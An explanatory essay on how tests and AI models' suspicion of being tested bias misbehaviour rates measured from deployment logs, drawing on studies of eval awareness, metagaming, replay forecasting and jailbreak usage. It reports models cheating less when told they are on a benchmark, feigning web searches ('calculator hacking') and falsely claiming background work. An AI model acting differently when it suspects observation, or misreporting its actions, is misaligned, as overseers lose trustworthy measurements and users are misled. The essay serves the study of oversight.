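# Tests and test suspicion in AI deployment traffic, and how they bias measured behaviour

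## How behaviour is measured from deployment logs, and how tests get into them

A released AI model's deployment traffic (also called production traffic) consists of its conversations and the sessions in which it works through a task as an agent. Companies that offer models to the public store this traffic in deployment logs. Developers use the logs to estimate how a model behaves, such as how often it invents a fact or tells a user that it has finished work it never did. They sample logged answers, have a second AI model check each one for a given fault, and report the share that have it.

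Such figures are attractive because they come from real use. But some users in the logs are only testing the model, and some ordinary requests look like tests. If models act differently when they suspect a test, the logs may contain some of the distortion that developers used them to avoid. These exchanges may be too few to matter, or they may be concentrated where misbehaviour is so rare that each case noticeably changes the measured rate. It is also possible that newer models suspect tests so readily that it hardly matters whether the user is testing them.

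### Why developers turned to logs

The older way to learn about a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in a given kind of situation, is to construct the situation. An evaluator writes a prompt or builds a simulated workplace, then scores how the model responds. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that collections of such tests cover too little of what users do and favour prompts chosen because they cause failures, so the results are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in practice. Models also often recognise that they are being tested.

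*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early case of test suspicion. During a retrieval test, Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, speculated that a passage had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Li and colleagues showed twelve newer models a mixture of test and real transcripts and asked which came from tests. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A test cue is any feature of the input that makes a model judge a test more likely. Williams and colleagues found that exam-style questions and requests for a file named solution.py were typical cues.

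Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, which biases the measurement. In November 2026, peralice reported a quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a coding task that gives the model a chance to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence at the top of the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same addition lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is enough to make a good test score hard to interpret.

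The error can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six models they studied did worse in the tests. A developer therefore cannot correct for the error simply by marking test scores down. In at least one case, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

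### How a rate comes out of a log

Williams and colleagues describe the procedure in detail for ChatGPT, starting with which traffic they counted. They used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying information removed. They left out OpenAI's own employees, enterprise customers, Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which outside software calls the model. These exclusions probably remove some tests, since staff checking a new release and programmers running scripts are likely testers. The GPT-5 sample began on the day of release, but the GPT-5.4 sample ran from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release, which skips the launch week, when people are presumably most curious about a new model.

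The researchers sample turns uniformly from the eligible traffic, where a turn is one user message or one model response. Common uses of the model therefore appear often in the sample and unusual ones rarely.

A language model acting as grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, then labels each sampled response, following written instructions that define one fault. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Some concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and others concern misaligned conduct, such as claiming first-hand experience of the physical world. The grader labels only the final assistant turn, so earlier slips in the conversation do not count. For misaligned conduct, it also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Some categories are hard to judge without it. For example, "fabricated facts" covers only statements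 that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates that they are not.

The rest is division. If K of N sampled turns carry the label, the misbehaviour rate is

100,000 × K / N

per 100,000 turns. GPT-5.4 told users that it was working in the background, when it was not, in 8.3 of every 100,000 turns. In a sample of 700,000, about the number of conversations that Williams and colleagues drew for that model, this comes to some 58 turns. Chance alone would typically move such a count by about 8 in either direction (roughly the square root of 58), so the rate is uncertain by more than a tenth before anyone asks who was typing.

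Rarer faults may not appear in the sample at all. If a fault has probability p per turn, the chance that it is absent from all N sampled turns is (1 − p)^N, which falls to about 5% when p × N reaches 3. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) therefore gives the rule of thumb that a fault needs a true rate of roughly 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

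Developers also check the results of deployment simulation against the same counts. In deployment simulation, a developer replays the opening of a real conversation and has a new model write the next response. Anthropic also measures behaviour from real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), automated classifiers rated conversations with Claude from "none" to "severe" for such things as the potential to distort a user's view of reality, and no person reviewed the raw text.

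Logs have weaknesses unrelated to tests. In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI notes that monitors miss some misbehaviour, that changes in users and tasks complicate comparisons between models, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done without them.

The procedure doesn't establish why the user wrote. Treating the resulting rate as the model's disposition in real use assumes that the people in the log wanted help and that the model took them to want it, and either assumption could be wrong. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. In about 3% of their sample, the user sent only a greeting. Some of those people may have had a question in mind and lost interest, and others may just have wanted to see what would happen, but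 the two cases look the same in the log.

### Being a test and being taken for one

The two halves of the assumption correspond to two easily confused questions: whether an interaction is a test, and whether the model believes it is.

Whether a message is a test depends on the sender's purpose. The sender of a test wants to learn about the model from its output, whereas in real use a person or a piece of software needs the output. Li and colleagues dropped one question from an earlier study because it was worded as if real traffic always came from a human, and so mislabelled traffic from software such as an automatic e-mail sorter. Some tests come from red-teamers, who deliberately try to make the model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Ordinary users may also send informal tests, which are prompts meant to show what the model can or will do, without needing the answer. A message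 can also have mixed purposes, as when a doctor asks about a drug she knows well before trusting the model with one she does not.

A model's suspicion is its belief, right or wrong, that it is in a test. "Belief" here means that the model's processing represents the interaction as a test in a way that could affect the output. It implies nothing about consciousness. Suspicion comes in degrees, which a table with two columns can't show. The table's examples are invented.

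| | The model takes it for real use | The model takes it for a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody needs the answer** | A tenant pastes in a letter from her landlord and asks whether the notice period is lawful. The model treats her as a tenant with a problem. | A student pastes in a chemistry question with four lettered options and no other text. The model takes it for a benchmark item. |
| **Somebody is testing the model** | A red-teamer poses as an impatient customer and asks how the report is coming along, to see whether the model will claim work it is not doing. The model takes the customer to be genuine. | A user sends a river-crossing riddle, altered so that the boat holds everyone at once. The model recognises a trick question. |

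An observer effect is a change in behaviour caused by the subject's belief that it is being observed or tested. In people, it is known as the Hawthorne effect. A hidden camera has no such effect on a person who never suspects it, and the same is true of the red-teamer in the table. The model receives only text, so it can detect the sender's purpose only from clues in that text. If a real customer who was confused about what the model can do typed exactly the same words in the same context, the model's answers would come from the same probability distribution. What the red-teamer learns about how the model answers that message therefore also applies to the customer.

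Red-teamers can still distort the measured rate by adding situations that would otherwise be rare. Few real customers ask a chatbot for news of a report it is not writing, but a red-teamer may ask fifty times in different words. GPT-5.4 would have falsely claimed to be working in the background in 58 turns. If 20 of those turns came from people trying to elicit that lie, they would account for about a third of the measured rate, although they make up fewer than 3 in every 100,000 turns in the sample. The model would have responded the same way to anyone who sent such messages, but ordinary users send them less often, so the measured rate would be too high for ordinary use.

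The rate correctly measures how often the released model produces false claims across all its users, including red-teamers, but it is inaccurate as an estimate of how often people who rely on the model are misled.

The student's question, by contrast, belongs in the log, since it is real use and she may act on the answer. But if the model handles benchmark items differently, for example by committing to one option where it would otherwise have admitted doubt, her turn records how the model behaves when it suspects a test. The riddle can distort the rate in both ways, because nobody needed it answered and the model may answer it as it would a test. Removing every tester from the log would remove the riddle and the red-teamer's fifty messages but leave the student's turn unchanged. If the model never suspected a test, it would treat the student like any other user, but the red-teamer's messages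 would still be in the log.

### How researchers look for suspicion

Researchers could ask a sender about their purpose, but they have to infer a model's suspicion from what it does. The most direct sign is verbalised awareness, where the model states its suspicion in its reasoning or answer. Williams and colleagues count this as one of their 20 categories, alongside harassment and invented facts. Because a model can also suspect a test without writing about it, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such statements as a lower bound on suspicion.

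Metagaming is broader than test suspicion. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use the word for reasoning about how an interaction is graded or overseen, beyond what is in the task itself. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it has no doubt that the user is real.

In prompted detection, a researcher shows a model a finished transcript and asks a question such as "Do you think the interaction is from an evaluation of the language model?" This measures the model's ability to tell tests from real use, but doesn't show whether the model would have suspected a test without being asked. Williams and colleagues applied the method to real ChatGPT conversations. On an informal reading, the conversations flagged as tests came largely from users trying out the model's abilities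 and people seeking help with school assignments. Williams and colleagues call both groups false positives because both came from production traffic. Judged by the sender's purpose, however, only the schoolwork conversations were false positives, because the other users were in fact testing the model.

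## The case that production traffic is almost free of test cues

On the most favourable view of deployment logs, models meet so few test cues that suspicion can hardly change a measured rate. The best evidence for this view comes from Williams and colleagues, who looked for signs of suspicion in about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations, a comparable number of replayed ones and six kinds of traditional evaluation. The signs were much rarer in the real conversations than in the evaluations, and rarer still in the replays.

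### How a replay works

The researchers made this comparison to check deployment simulation, which forecasts a new model's faults from users' own conversations instead of invented situations.

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how a planned successor, GPT-5.4, will behave. The researchers pick user messages at random from GPT-5.2's traffic, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have GPT-5.4 write the next response. Williams and colleagues write this as 5.4 → 5.2, where the first model writes the responses and the second is the one whose traffic supplied the conversations.

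An automated audit then searches the new responses for kinds of misconduct not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add what it finds, finalize the grader's instructions for every category, and use the share of responses showing each kind of misconduct as the forecast. After release, they apply the same graders to GPT-5.4's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast. Looking back at earlier releases, they concluded that before GPT-5.1 came out, the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web.

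Each replay covers a single response, so it cannot show how the user would react to the new model's answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement.

In a replay, the new model receives what a person typed in its original context, so any test cue in that text was already there in production. Williams and colleagues therefore expected replays to produce less suspicion than invented tests, and they set out to measure the difference.

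### Three measures of suspicion

The comparison covered three kinds of transcripts, all with responses written by GPT-5.2: production conversations, replays of GPT-5.2 on its own traffic (5.2 → 5.2), and runs of traditional evaluations.

Two of the six kinds of evaluation concern alignment. The scheming tests include a scenario that tempts an agent to falsify a log, and the reward-hacking tests include coding tasks that are impossible as specified. The other four measure capability. SWE-Bench consists of problems from real software projects, AIME is a mathematics competition, and OpenAI-Proof QA and MonorepoBench are OpenAI's private collections of questions and coding tasks. Williams and colleagues chose a mixture so the result would not depend on whether the model already knew a test or needed tools for it.

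GPT-5.2 was the judge, in separate calls. For prompted detection, the judge received a finished transcript in a fresh context and classified it as production traffic or an evaluation.

To measure verbalised awareness, a monitor read the chain of thought and scored whether the model had explicitly reasoned that its alignment was being evaluated. Writing "this is probably a maths benchmark" would not count.

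Another monitor looked for metagaming. A model can reason about oversight without suspecting a test, so this monitor catches much that the monitor for verbalised awareness misses.

The table gives the percentage of transcripts that each measure flagged, as Williams and colleagues report it.

| Transcripts | Prompted detection | Verbalised awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
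| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Scheming tests | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89 | 0 | 0.84 |
| MonorepoBench | 99.51 | 0 | 16.91 |

When prompted, GPT-5.2 distinguished evaluations from production traffic almost completely. It recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of evaluation. It also labelled about one in nineteen production conversations as evaluations, and some of these labels were correct.

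Verbalised awareness was much rarer. The production figure of 0.018% is about 54 conversations out of 299,000. In the scheming tests, the model stated its suspicion in more than a quarter of runs, nearly 1,500 times the production rate. The zeros for the capability tests are expected, because the monitor covered only talk of alignment evaluations. The evidence for a contrast with production therefore comes only from the two alignment rows.

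The metagaming figures vary more between tests. Reward-hacking tests produced such reasoning over 600 times as often as production traffic did, but OpenAI-Proof QA produced it only seven times as often, and that ratio depends on three transcripts out of 359. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every AIME transcript as a test when asked, yet it reasoned about grading or oversight in only 1.46% of them, so a model can evidently take part in an obvious test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

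Monitors also scored how far reasoning about testing affected the model's decisions, and found an influence more often in the alignment evaluations than in the replays. By this measure, the few remarks about testing in replayed traffic also affected the model's behaviour less.

### Support from a later model and another developer

The comparison covers only GPT-5.2, but Williams and colleagues also used a different grader to track verbalised awareness in production for both GPT-5.2 and its successor, GPT-5.4. The rate fell from 10.3 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 2.2 for GPT-5.4. The forecast for GPT-5.4, based on replaying it on the older model's traffic, was 2.7 per 100,000.

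This is stronger evidence for replays than the match in the table, because the researchers fixed the forecast before they looked at the production outcomes. The drop is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.4 may have suspected tests less often or written about its suspicions less often, and the GPT-5.4 sample left out the week after release.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a technique for turning a model's internal activations into readable explanations, which can reveal suspicion that the model never writes down. The explanations indicated awareness of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never stated any suspicion there, and less than 1% on real conversations from claude.ai users who had opted in to training.

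"Less than 1%" is a loose limit, more than 50 times OpenAI's figure for verbalised awareness. But the result comes from a different company's model and does not depend on what the model writes, so it is harder to dismiss the low production figures as a peculiarity of GPT-5.2 or of its written reasoning.

### From rare suspicion to a small error

If suspicion is this rare, it should have little effect on a misbehaviour rate. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *s* of turns, that it never misbehaves in those turns, and that it would otherwise have misbehaved in them as often as anywhere else. The log then gives

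measured rate = (1 − s) × rate without suspicion.

Suppose a fault would occur in 100 of every 100,000 turns if the model never suspected a test. Even if the model had suspected a test while answering in every production conversation that GPT-5.2 flagged, *s* would be 0.0538 and the measured rate would be 94.6 per 100,000. Using the metagaming figure for *s* instead would give a rate of 99.9.

Forecasts from replays have far larger errors. Williams and colleagues measure each error as a ratio, so a forecast of 10 is wrong by a factor of 2 if the true rate is either 5 or 20. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases it covers. Individual forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the production rate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted responses that encourage emotional reliance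 on the model in 10.6 of every 100,000 turns and found them in 32.1.

The worst forecast for that model was for calculator hacking. The replays gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the production rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

They also traced where the errors came from. They first replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. A perfect replay should reproduce the production rate apart from chance, so any larger gap must come from differences between the replay environment and the live one. They then compared those replays with replays of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's traffic to see how much the change in users' messages contributed to the errors.

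The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replays with a different pipeline from the one that served users, a problem they have since fixed. The environment error could also include effects of artificial cues in the replays, but suspicion was lower in the replays than in production on all three measures, so such cues are unlikely to explain a factor of 21.

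In production, the weekly rate of a fault often varied more during a single model's deployment than it did from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model, may explain part of this variation.

The forecasts had trouble beating the assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the old one. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but the preregistered test of overall accuracy showed no advantage. They did better where accuracy mattered more, beating the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half. On these figures, a developer who wants better forecasts would do well to repair the replay environment and use recent conversations before worrying about the occasional user who asks a trick question.

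I think this argument is sound for common faults, but it depends on suspicion being spread evenly.

Metagaming appeared in only 0.12% of turns, but that is 120 in every 100,000, and 17 of the 20 tracked categories were rarer than that in GPT-5.2's production traffic. Calculator hacking was measured at 11.0 per 100,000 turns, so if a tenth of the metagaming turns also contained it, they would account for its entire measured rate. Williams and colleagues do not report how often suspicion and each fault occurred together, so suspicion could still have a large effect on a rare fault despite being uncommon overall.

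### The traffic outside the sample

The figures cover people who chat with the consumer version of ChatGPT and let OpenAI use their data. Williams and colleagues excluded the API and OpenAI's own employees, which probably removed most professional testers, and excluded Codex, which removed the coding agents.

Not all the exclusions make tests look rarer than they are. Someone who uploads a contract or a spreadsheet usually wants something done with it, so leaving out attachments probably removed more real work than testing. The effect of leaving out Temporary Chats is hard to guess, since people may use them for private troubles as well as for experiments.

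The gap matters most for agents, because a coding agent sees files, error messages and tool output, any of which may look staged, whereas a chat model sees mainly what the user writes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of the company's internal Codex traffic. But Hsu and Arnesen found verbalised awareness in 4.6% to 23.5% of real Codex cases, depending on the model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

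Both findings could be right. Hsu and Arnesen chose cases that resembled a safety test about respecting warnings, so their figures don't show how common suspicion is across all Codex traffic. The figures do suggest that suspicion can be very rare overall but common in the situations safety researchers care about.

### What a match with production can show

All three rates for the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates, and OpenAI concluded that models do not seem able to tell the two apart. For ordinary chat, the comparison's design makes a close match likely, because the replayed conversations began the same way as real ones and GPT-5.2 wrote the final response in both. A judge who reads two such transcripts can use little except that response to tell them apart.

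A match also doesn't measure how many cues the two have in common. For instance, the student's chemistry question would look as much like a benchmark item in a replay as it did in the original conversation.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible user or tool response. The researchers took tasks from real sessions that their colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had with the coding agent Claude Code, and reran them in a simulated environment. When models were shown a real and a simulated session side by side, the best model picked out the simulated one in only 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers used the same environment for scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they tested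 judged the sessions more test-like than real ones.

The environment was convincing, but the sabotage tasks still looked like tests. Souly and colleagues argue that the model's suspicion does not bias a forecast if the same tasks occur equally often in deployment, because the deployed model would be suspicious too. This is a good defence of using replays to predict what a log will contain. It does not help a developer who wants to know how the model behaves when it is sure that someone needs the answer, because suspicion would distort the replay and the log in the same way.

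Verbalised awareness appeared in about 21 of 300,000 replays, compared with about 54 of 299,000 production conversations, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Real use therefore seems to contain something that prompts suspicion and that the replays only partly reproduce. Tool failures are one possible cause, because a file that changes unexpectedly or a service that returns an odd error can look like a trap.

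### Simulated tools can bring the cues back

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return. A developer cannot run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it will damage them. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tool responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, separately from the comparison of ChatGPT traffic.

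The researchers checked the result by giving a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared opening of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asking it to identify the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated continuation in 11.6% of cases. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

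That result is impressive, but the researchers had adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this kind of judge. A more capable model may detect cues that GPT-5.4 missed. In its December 2026 post, OpenAI acknowledges that deployment simulation has the same test-awareness problem as fixed tests. Even when the task comes from real use, inconsistent tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial and change the model's behaviour.

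This warning applies to replays, not to the logs themselves, because tools in a live session return genuine results. But developers rely on replays to learn about a model before it has logs of its own, and OpenAI expects each generation to be better at spotting such artefacts. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the comparison don't show how often a newer agent will suspect a test.

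## The case that users who test the model distort the rates

On a second view, the low suspicion figures for ChatGPT are largely inconclusive, because the rates depend on who uses the model and what situations they create.

No major developer appears to have published the share of testers in its current traffic. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers messages from personal ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. It sorts them by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is expressing a view or feeling. It has no category for tests, so a question meant to trick the model presumably counts as a request for information. The most detailed evidence comes from two public collections of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and how each recruited its users affects what it can show.

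### How two public logs found their users

The first collection, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), came from two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and try out AI models. One chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to data collection and then confirm that their data could be published or shared. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the chatbots recorded about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

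The offer appealed to some people more than others. Zhao and colleagues believe most users probably had ties to the IT community, and they note that links to the chatbots circulated on several Reddit forums. They also suspect anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. The consent form probably deterred people with a confidential contract or a medical worry.

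*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later and larger version of WildChat with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, grouping users by the number of days they were active. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat use but only 3.5% of Copilot use, and programming made up 14.5% of WildChat use and 5.1% of Copilot use. WildChat's mix of purposes and subjects was closest to that of Copilot's most active users. Its recruitment seems to have favoured practised users over newcomers, so it would be wrong to treat the collection as mainly people briefly trying out a chatbot.

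The second collection is more plausibly a log of tests. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, gathered between April and August 2023. The website that collected them was also free to use without registration, and it kept visitors interested with a public leaderboard of models. Zheng and colleagues state that most of its users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try and test the latest models.

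This is the closest thing to a published share of testers in any large log, and it is a majority. But it is an impression rather than a count, and it describes a website built for judging models. It is therefore a poor estimate for ChatGPT, where many people want help with tasks such as writing a letter. Still, it shows that a collection of real users' conversations can consist largely of tests.

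### People trying out and comparing models

A curious user might type a greeting, ask the model what it can do, or give it a riddle. These users use the ordinary app or a free demo.

WildChat contains many conversations that fit this description. In the sample of about 100,000 that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% had two user turns or fewer, and the lone greetings mentioned earlier made up 3%. Someone who says hello, sees that the chatbot works and leaves would produce such a record, but so would someone whose connection failed. A conversation of one or two turns may also mean that the first answer was good enough, as it often is for a translation or a factual question.

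Two other figures make it harder to treat short conversations as a sign of testing. The average user message in WildChat was about 296 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A few very long messages could account for much of that average, but the difference suggests that many WildChat users brought a text or a detailed request. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that small talk and conversation about the chatbot made up 2.4% of use among less active users of both WildChat and Copilot. If WildChat's greetings came from testers attracted by its free access, one would expect more greetings there than in Copilot.

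There is some evidence that new users explore. Copilot users pursued roughly 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their recorded use than in the first, which Hicke and Tomlinson describe as a shift from exploration to exploitation. The pattern does not hold for all users, however, since the range widened over time among less active WildChat users. It also does not measure testing, because a person can explore a product by giving it real work.

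Most curious users probably lower the measured misbehaviour rate. A greeting, for example, adds one turn to the total and gives the model almost no opportunity to misbehave. If 3% of turns were greetings and all of them produced harmless answers, the measured rate would be 3% lower than without them. A trick question could instead raise the rate, because the user may be trying to make the model invent an answer.

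People who compare models tend to ask these more demanding questions, because they give two models the same prompt and need one that separates good answers from bad. The LMSYS website had one interface where users chose both models to compare, and another where the site picked two at random and hid their names. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many of the million conversations came from each interface.

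The comparison is even harder to detect on commercial services. A person who pastes a question into ChatGPT and then into Claude creates one ordinary-looking conversation in each company's log, and neither company can see the other conversation. A developer therefore could not work out the share of such users from its own traffic, though it could survey a sample of its users.

### Jailbreakers and red-teamers

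A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into producing output its developer has tried to prevent. Successful ones spread online, and Zhao and colleagues found that many in WildChat were exact copies of prompts in circulation. They counted uses of the seven most prominent and recorded how often the model's response triggered at least one of two automatic toxicity detectors. The table gives their figures and adds the number of uses per user.

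| Jailbreak prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

At most 1,297 users sent these prompts, or about 0.6% of the addresses in WildChat. The total would be lower if some people tried several of them. The share of users who tried any jailbreak must be higher, since the count omits less popular prompts and jailbreaks that users wrote themselves.

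But people who use jailbreaks are not necessarily testing the model. The Narotica prompt is a request for an interactive, sexually explicit story, and its users each used it more than 18 times on average. One or two attempts would have been enough to learn whether it worked, so these users evidently wanted the stories. The use of Do Anything Now looks more like curiosity, because it had the most users and the fewest uses per user, although its low success rate may have made people give up.

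*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat. Over a third involved fiction, including fan fiction and erotica, and heavy users produced much of it. Some asked for variations on the same story for months. In more than 30 conversations, one user revised a plot about a news editor who travels back to the 1990s. This user probably just wanted a better or different story, but in a log the series resembles an experiment in which a researcher changes a few words at a time.

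Cleaning a log by filtering out known jailbreaks would remove many requests from people who meant to read the output. The developer may not welcome those requests, but the resulting misbehaviour is part of how the model behaves in real use.

Red-teamers, by contrast, are testers by definition, and they are harder to find. Most professionals fall outside a sample of consumer chats, but amateurs use the same app as everyone else. A good red-teamer may also write like an ordinary customer, because developers guard against familiar jailbreaks first. A search for copied prompts would miss such red-teamers, and there seems to be no published estimate of how many there are.

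### Researchers and pasted benchmark questions

A researcher testing whether a model treats job applicants fairly might send it the same application a thousand times under different names. Researchers usually do this with a script that calls the API, so one study could outweigh thousands of ordinary users in API traffic. No developer appears to have published the share of requests that come from research.

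Free chat services attract scripts too. Zheng and colleagues grouped a sample of LMSYS conversations by topic and found that two of the 20 groups contained many prompts built from the same template, which scripts may have submitted in batches. Hicke and Tomlinson found spikes in the later part of the larger WildChat collection, with many identical templates for translation and for picking out names in a text. The spikes were so large that they used only conversations from before September 2024.

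They also removed addresses that were too busy or that appeared in too many places, since several people might share them. This removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, so fewer than 0.2% of the addresses had supplied about a fifth of the conversations. Some of these addresses may have belonged to offices or universities, and others may have been running scripts. The template alone would not show whether a script was translating product descriptions for a shop, which is real use, or measuring translation quality, which is a test.

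People also paste benchmark questions into chats, perhaps to see whether a new model gets a favourite one right. Zheng and colleagues warn that their collection may contain questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, but give no count. The only evidence for ChatGPT is the earlier remark by Williams and colleagues that the flagged chats were largely informal tests and schoolwork.

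Searching a log for known benchmark questions would give a minimum count of tests, but some benchmarks take their questions from users. Zheng and colleagues turned 200 difficult user prompts into a benchmark called Arena-Hard-200, and Zhao and colleagues set aside 14,743 WildChat conversations for another, WildBench. A match in a log may therefore come from someone testing the model or from someone who needed an answer.

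### Few testers, rare situations

Testers could distort the rates even if they are a small share of users. Most tracked faults are rare and occur only in particular situations, which ordinary users create occasionally and by accident. Many jailbreakers, like the red-teamer who asks fifty times about a report, create these situations on purpose and try again when the first attempt fails. Their share of the misbehaviour can therefore be many times their share of the traffic.

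If each use was one turn, the seven jailbreak prompts made up about 0.37% of all WildChat turns but produced an estimated 2.9% of the toxic responses, about eight times their share of the turns. Multiplying the uses of each prompt by its success rate gives a total of about 5,100 toxic responses. The same detectors flagged 6.58% of all chatbot turns, or roughly 174,000.

The result supports the mechanism, but the effect is small. About 97% of the toxic responses came from other turns, although some of those must have been later turns in the jailbroken conversations. Toxic output was also very common in WildChat by the standards of current products, at 6,580 of every 100,000 turns. A few thousand deliberate attempts make little difference to a rate that high, but they could account for most cases of a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns.

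The LMSYS figures show a larger effect when models are compared. For seven models, Zheng and colleagues report how many conversations had a user message flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool and how many had a flagged response. The tool flagged responses in 2.7% of conversations with Vicuna-13B and 21.6% of those with Vicuna-33B, a larger version of the same openly available model, so the larger model looks eight times worse.

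Almost all of the difference came from the users. Flagged user messages occurred in 3.2% of conversations with the smaller model and 22.8% with the larger, a ratio of about seven. For every 100 conversations with a flagged user message, there were about 85 with a flagged response from the smaller model and 95 from the larger, so the two models behaved similarly when users sent such messages. A small group of persistent users or a single script could have caused the gap. More than nine in ten of the larger model's flagged conversations were sexual, so many of those users may have wanted the output. Whatever their purpose, a developer who compared the two raw rates would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the models.

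Famous models may attract more of this attention. On the same site, 5.0% of GPT-4 conversations contained a flagged user message, compared with 2.3% for GPT-3.5. If people save their hardest attempts for the newest model, its log will contain more difficult situations than its predecessor's, and its rates will look worse even if both models would behave the same way in the same situations.

The choice of prompts can reverse a measured trend, as OpenAI's own evaluations show. The company keeps sets of "Challenging Prompts", production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On those about violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1. In production, the rate for that category fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns, and replays of uniformly sampled traffic correctly predicted the fall. Across 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor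 of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

OpenAI chose those prompts because models had failed on them, not because testers had written them, so the comparison is indirect. But it shows that behaviour in difficult situations can get worse while behaviour across all traffic gets better. If testers supplied a growing share of the difficult situations in a log, the overall rate could move in the opposite direction from the rate for other users.

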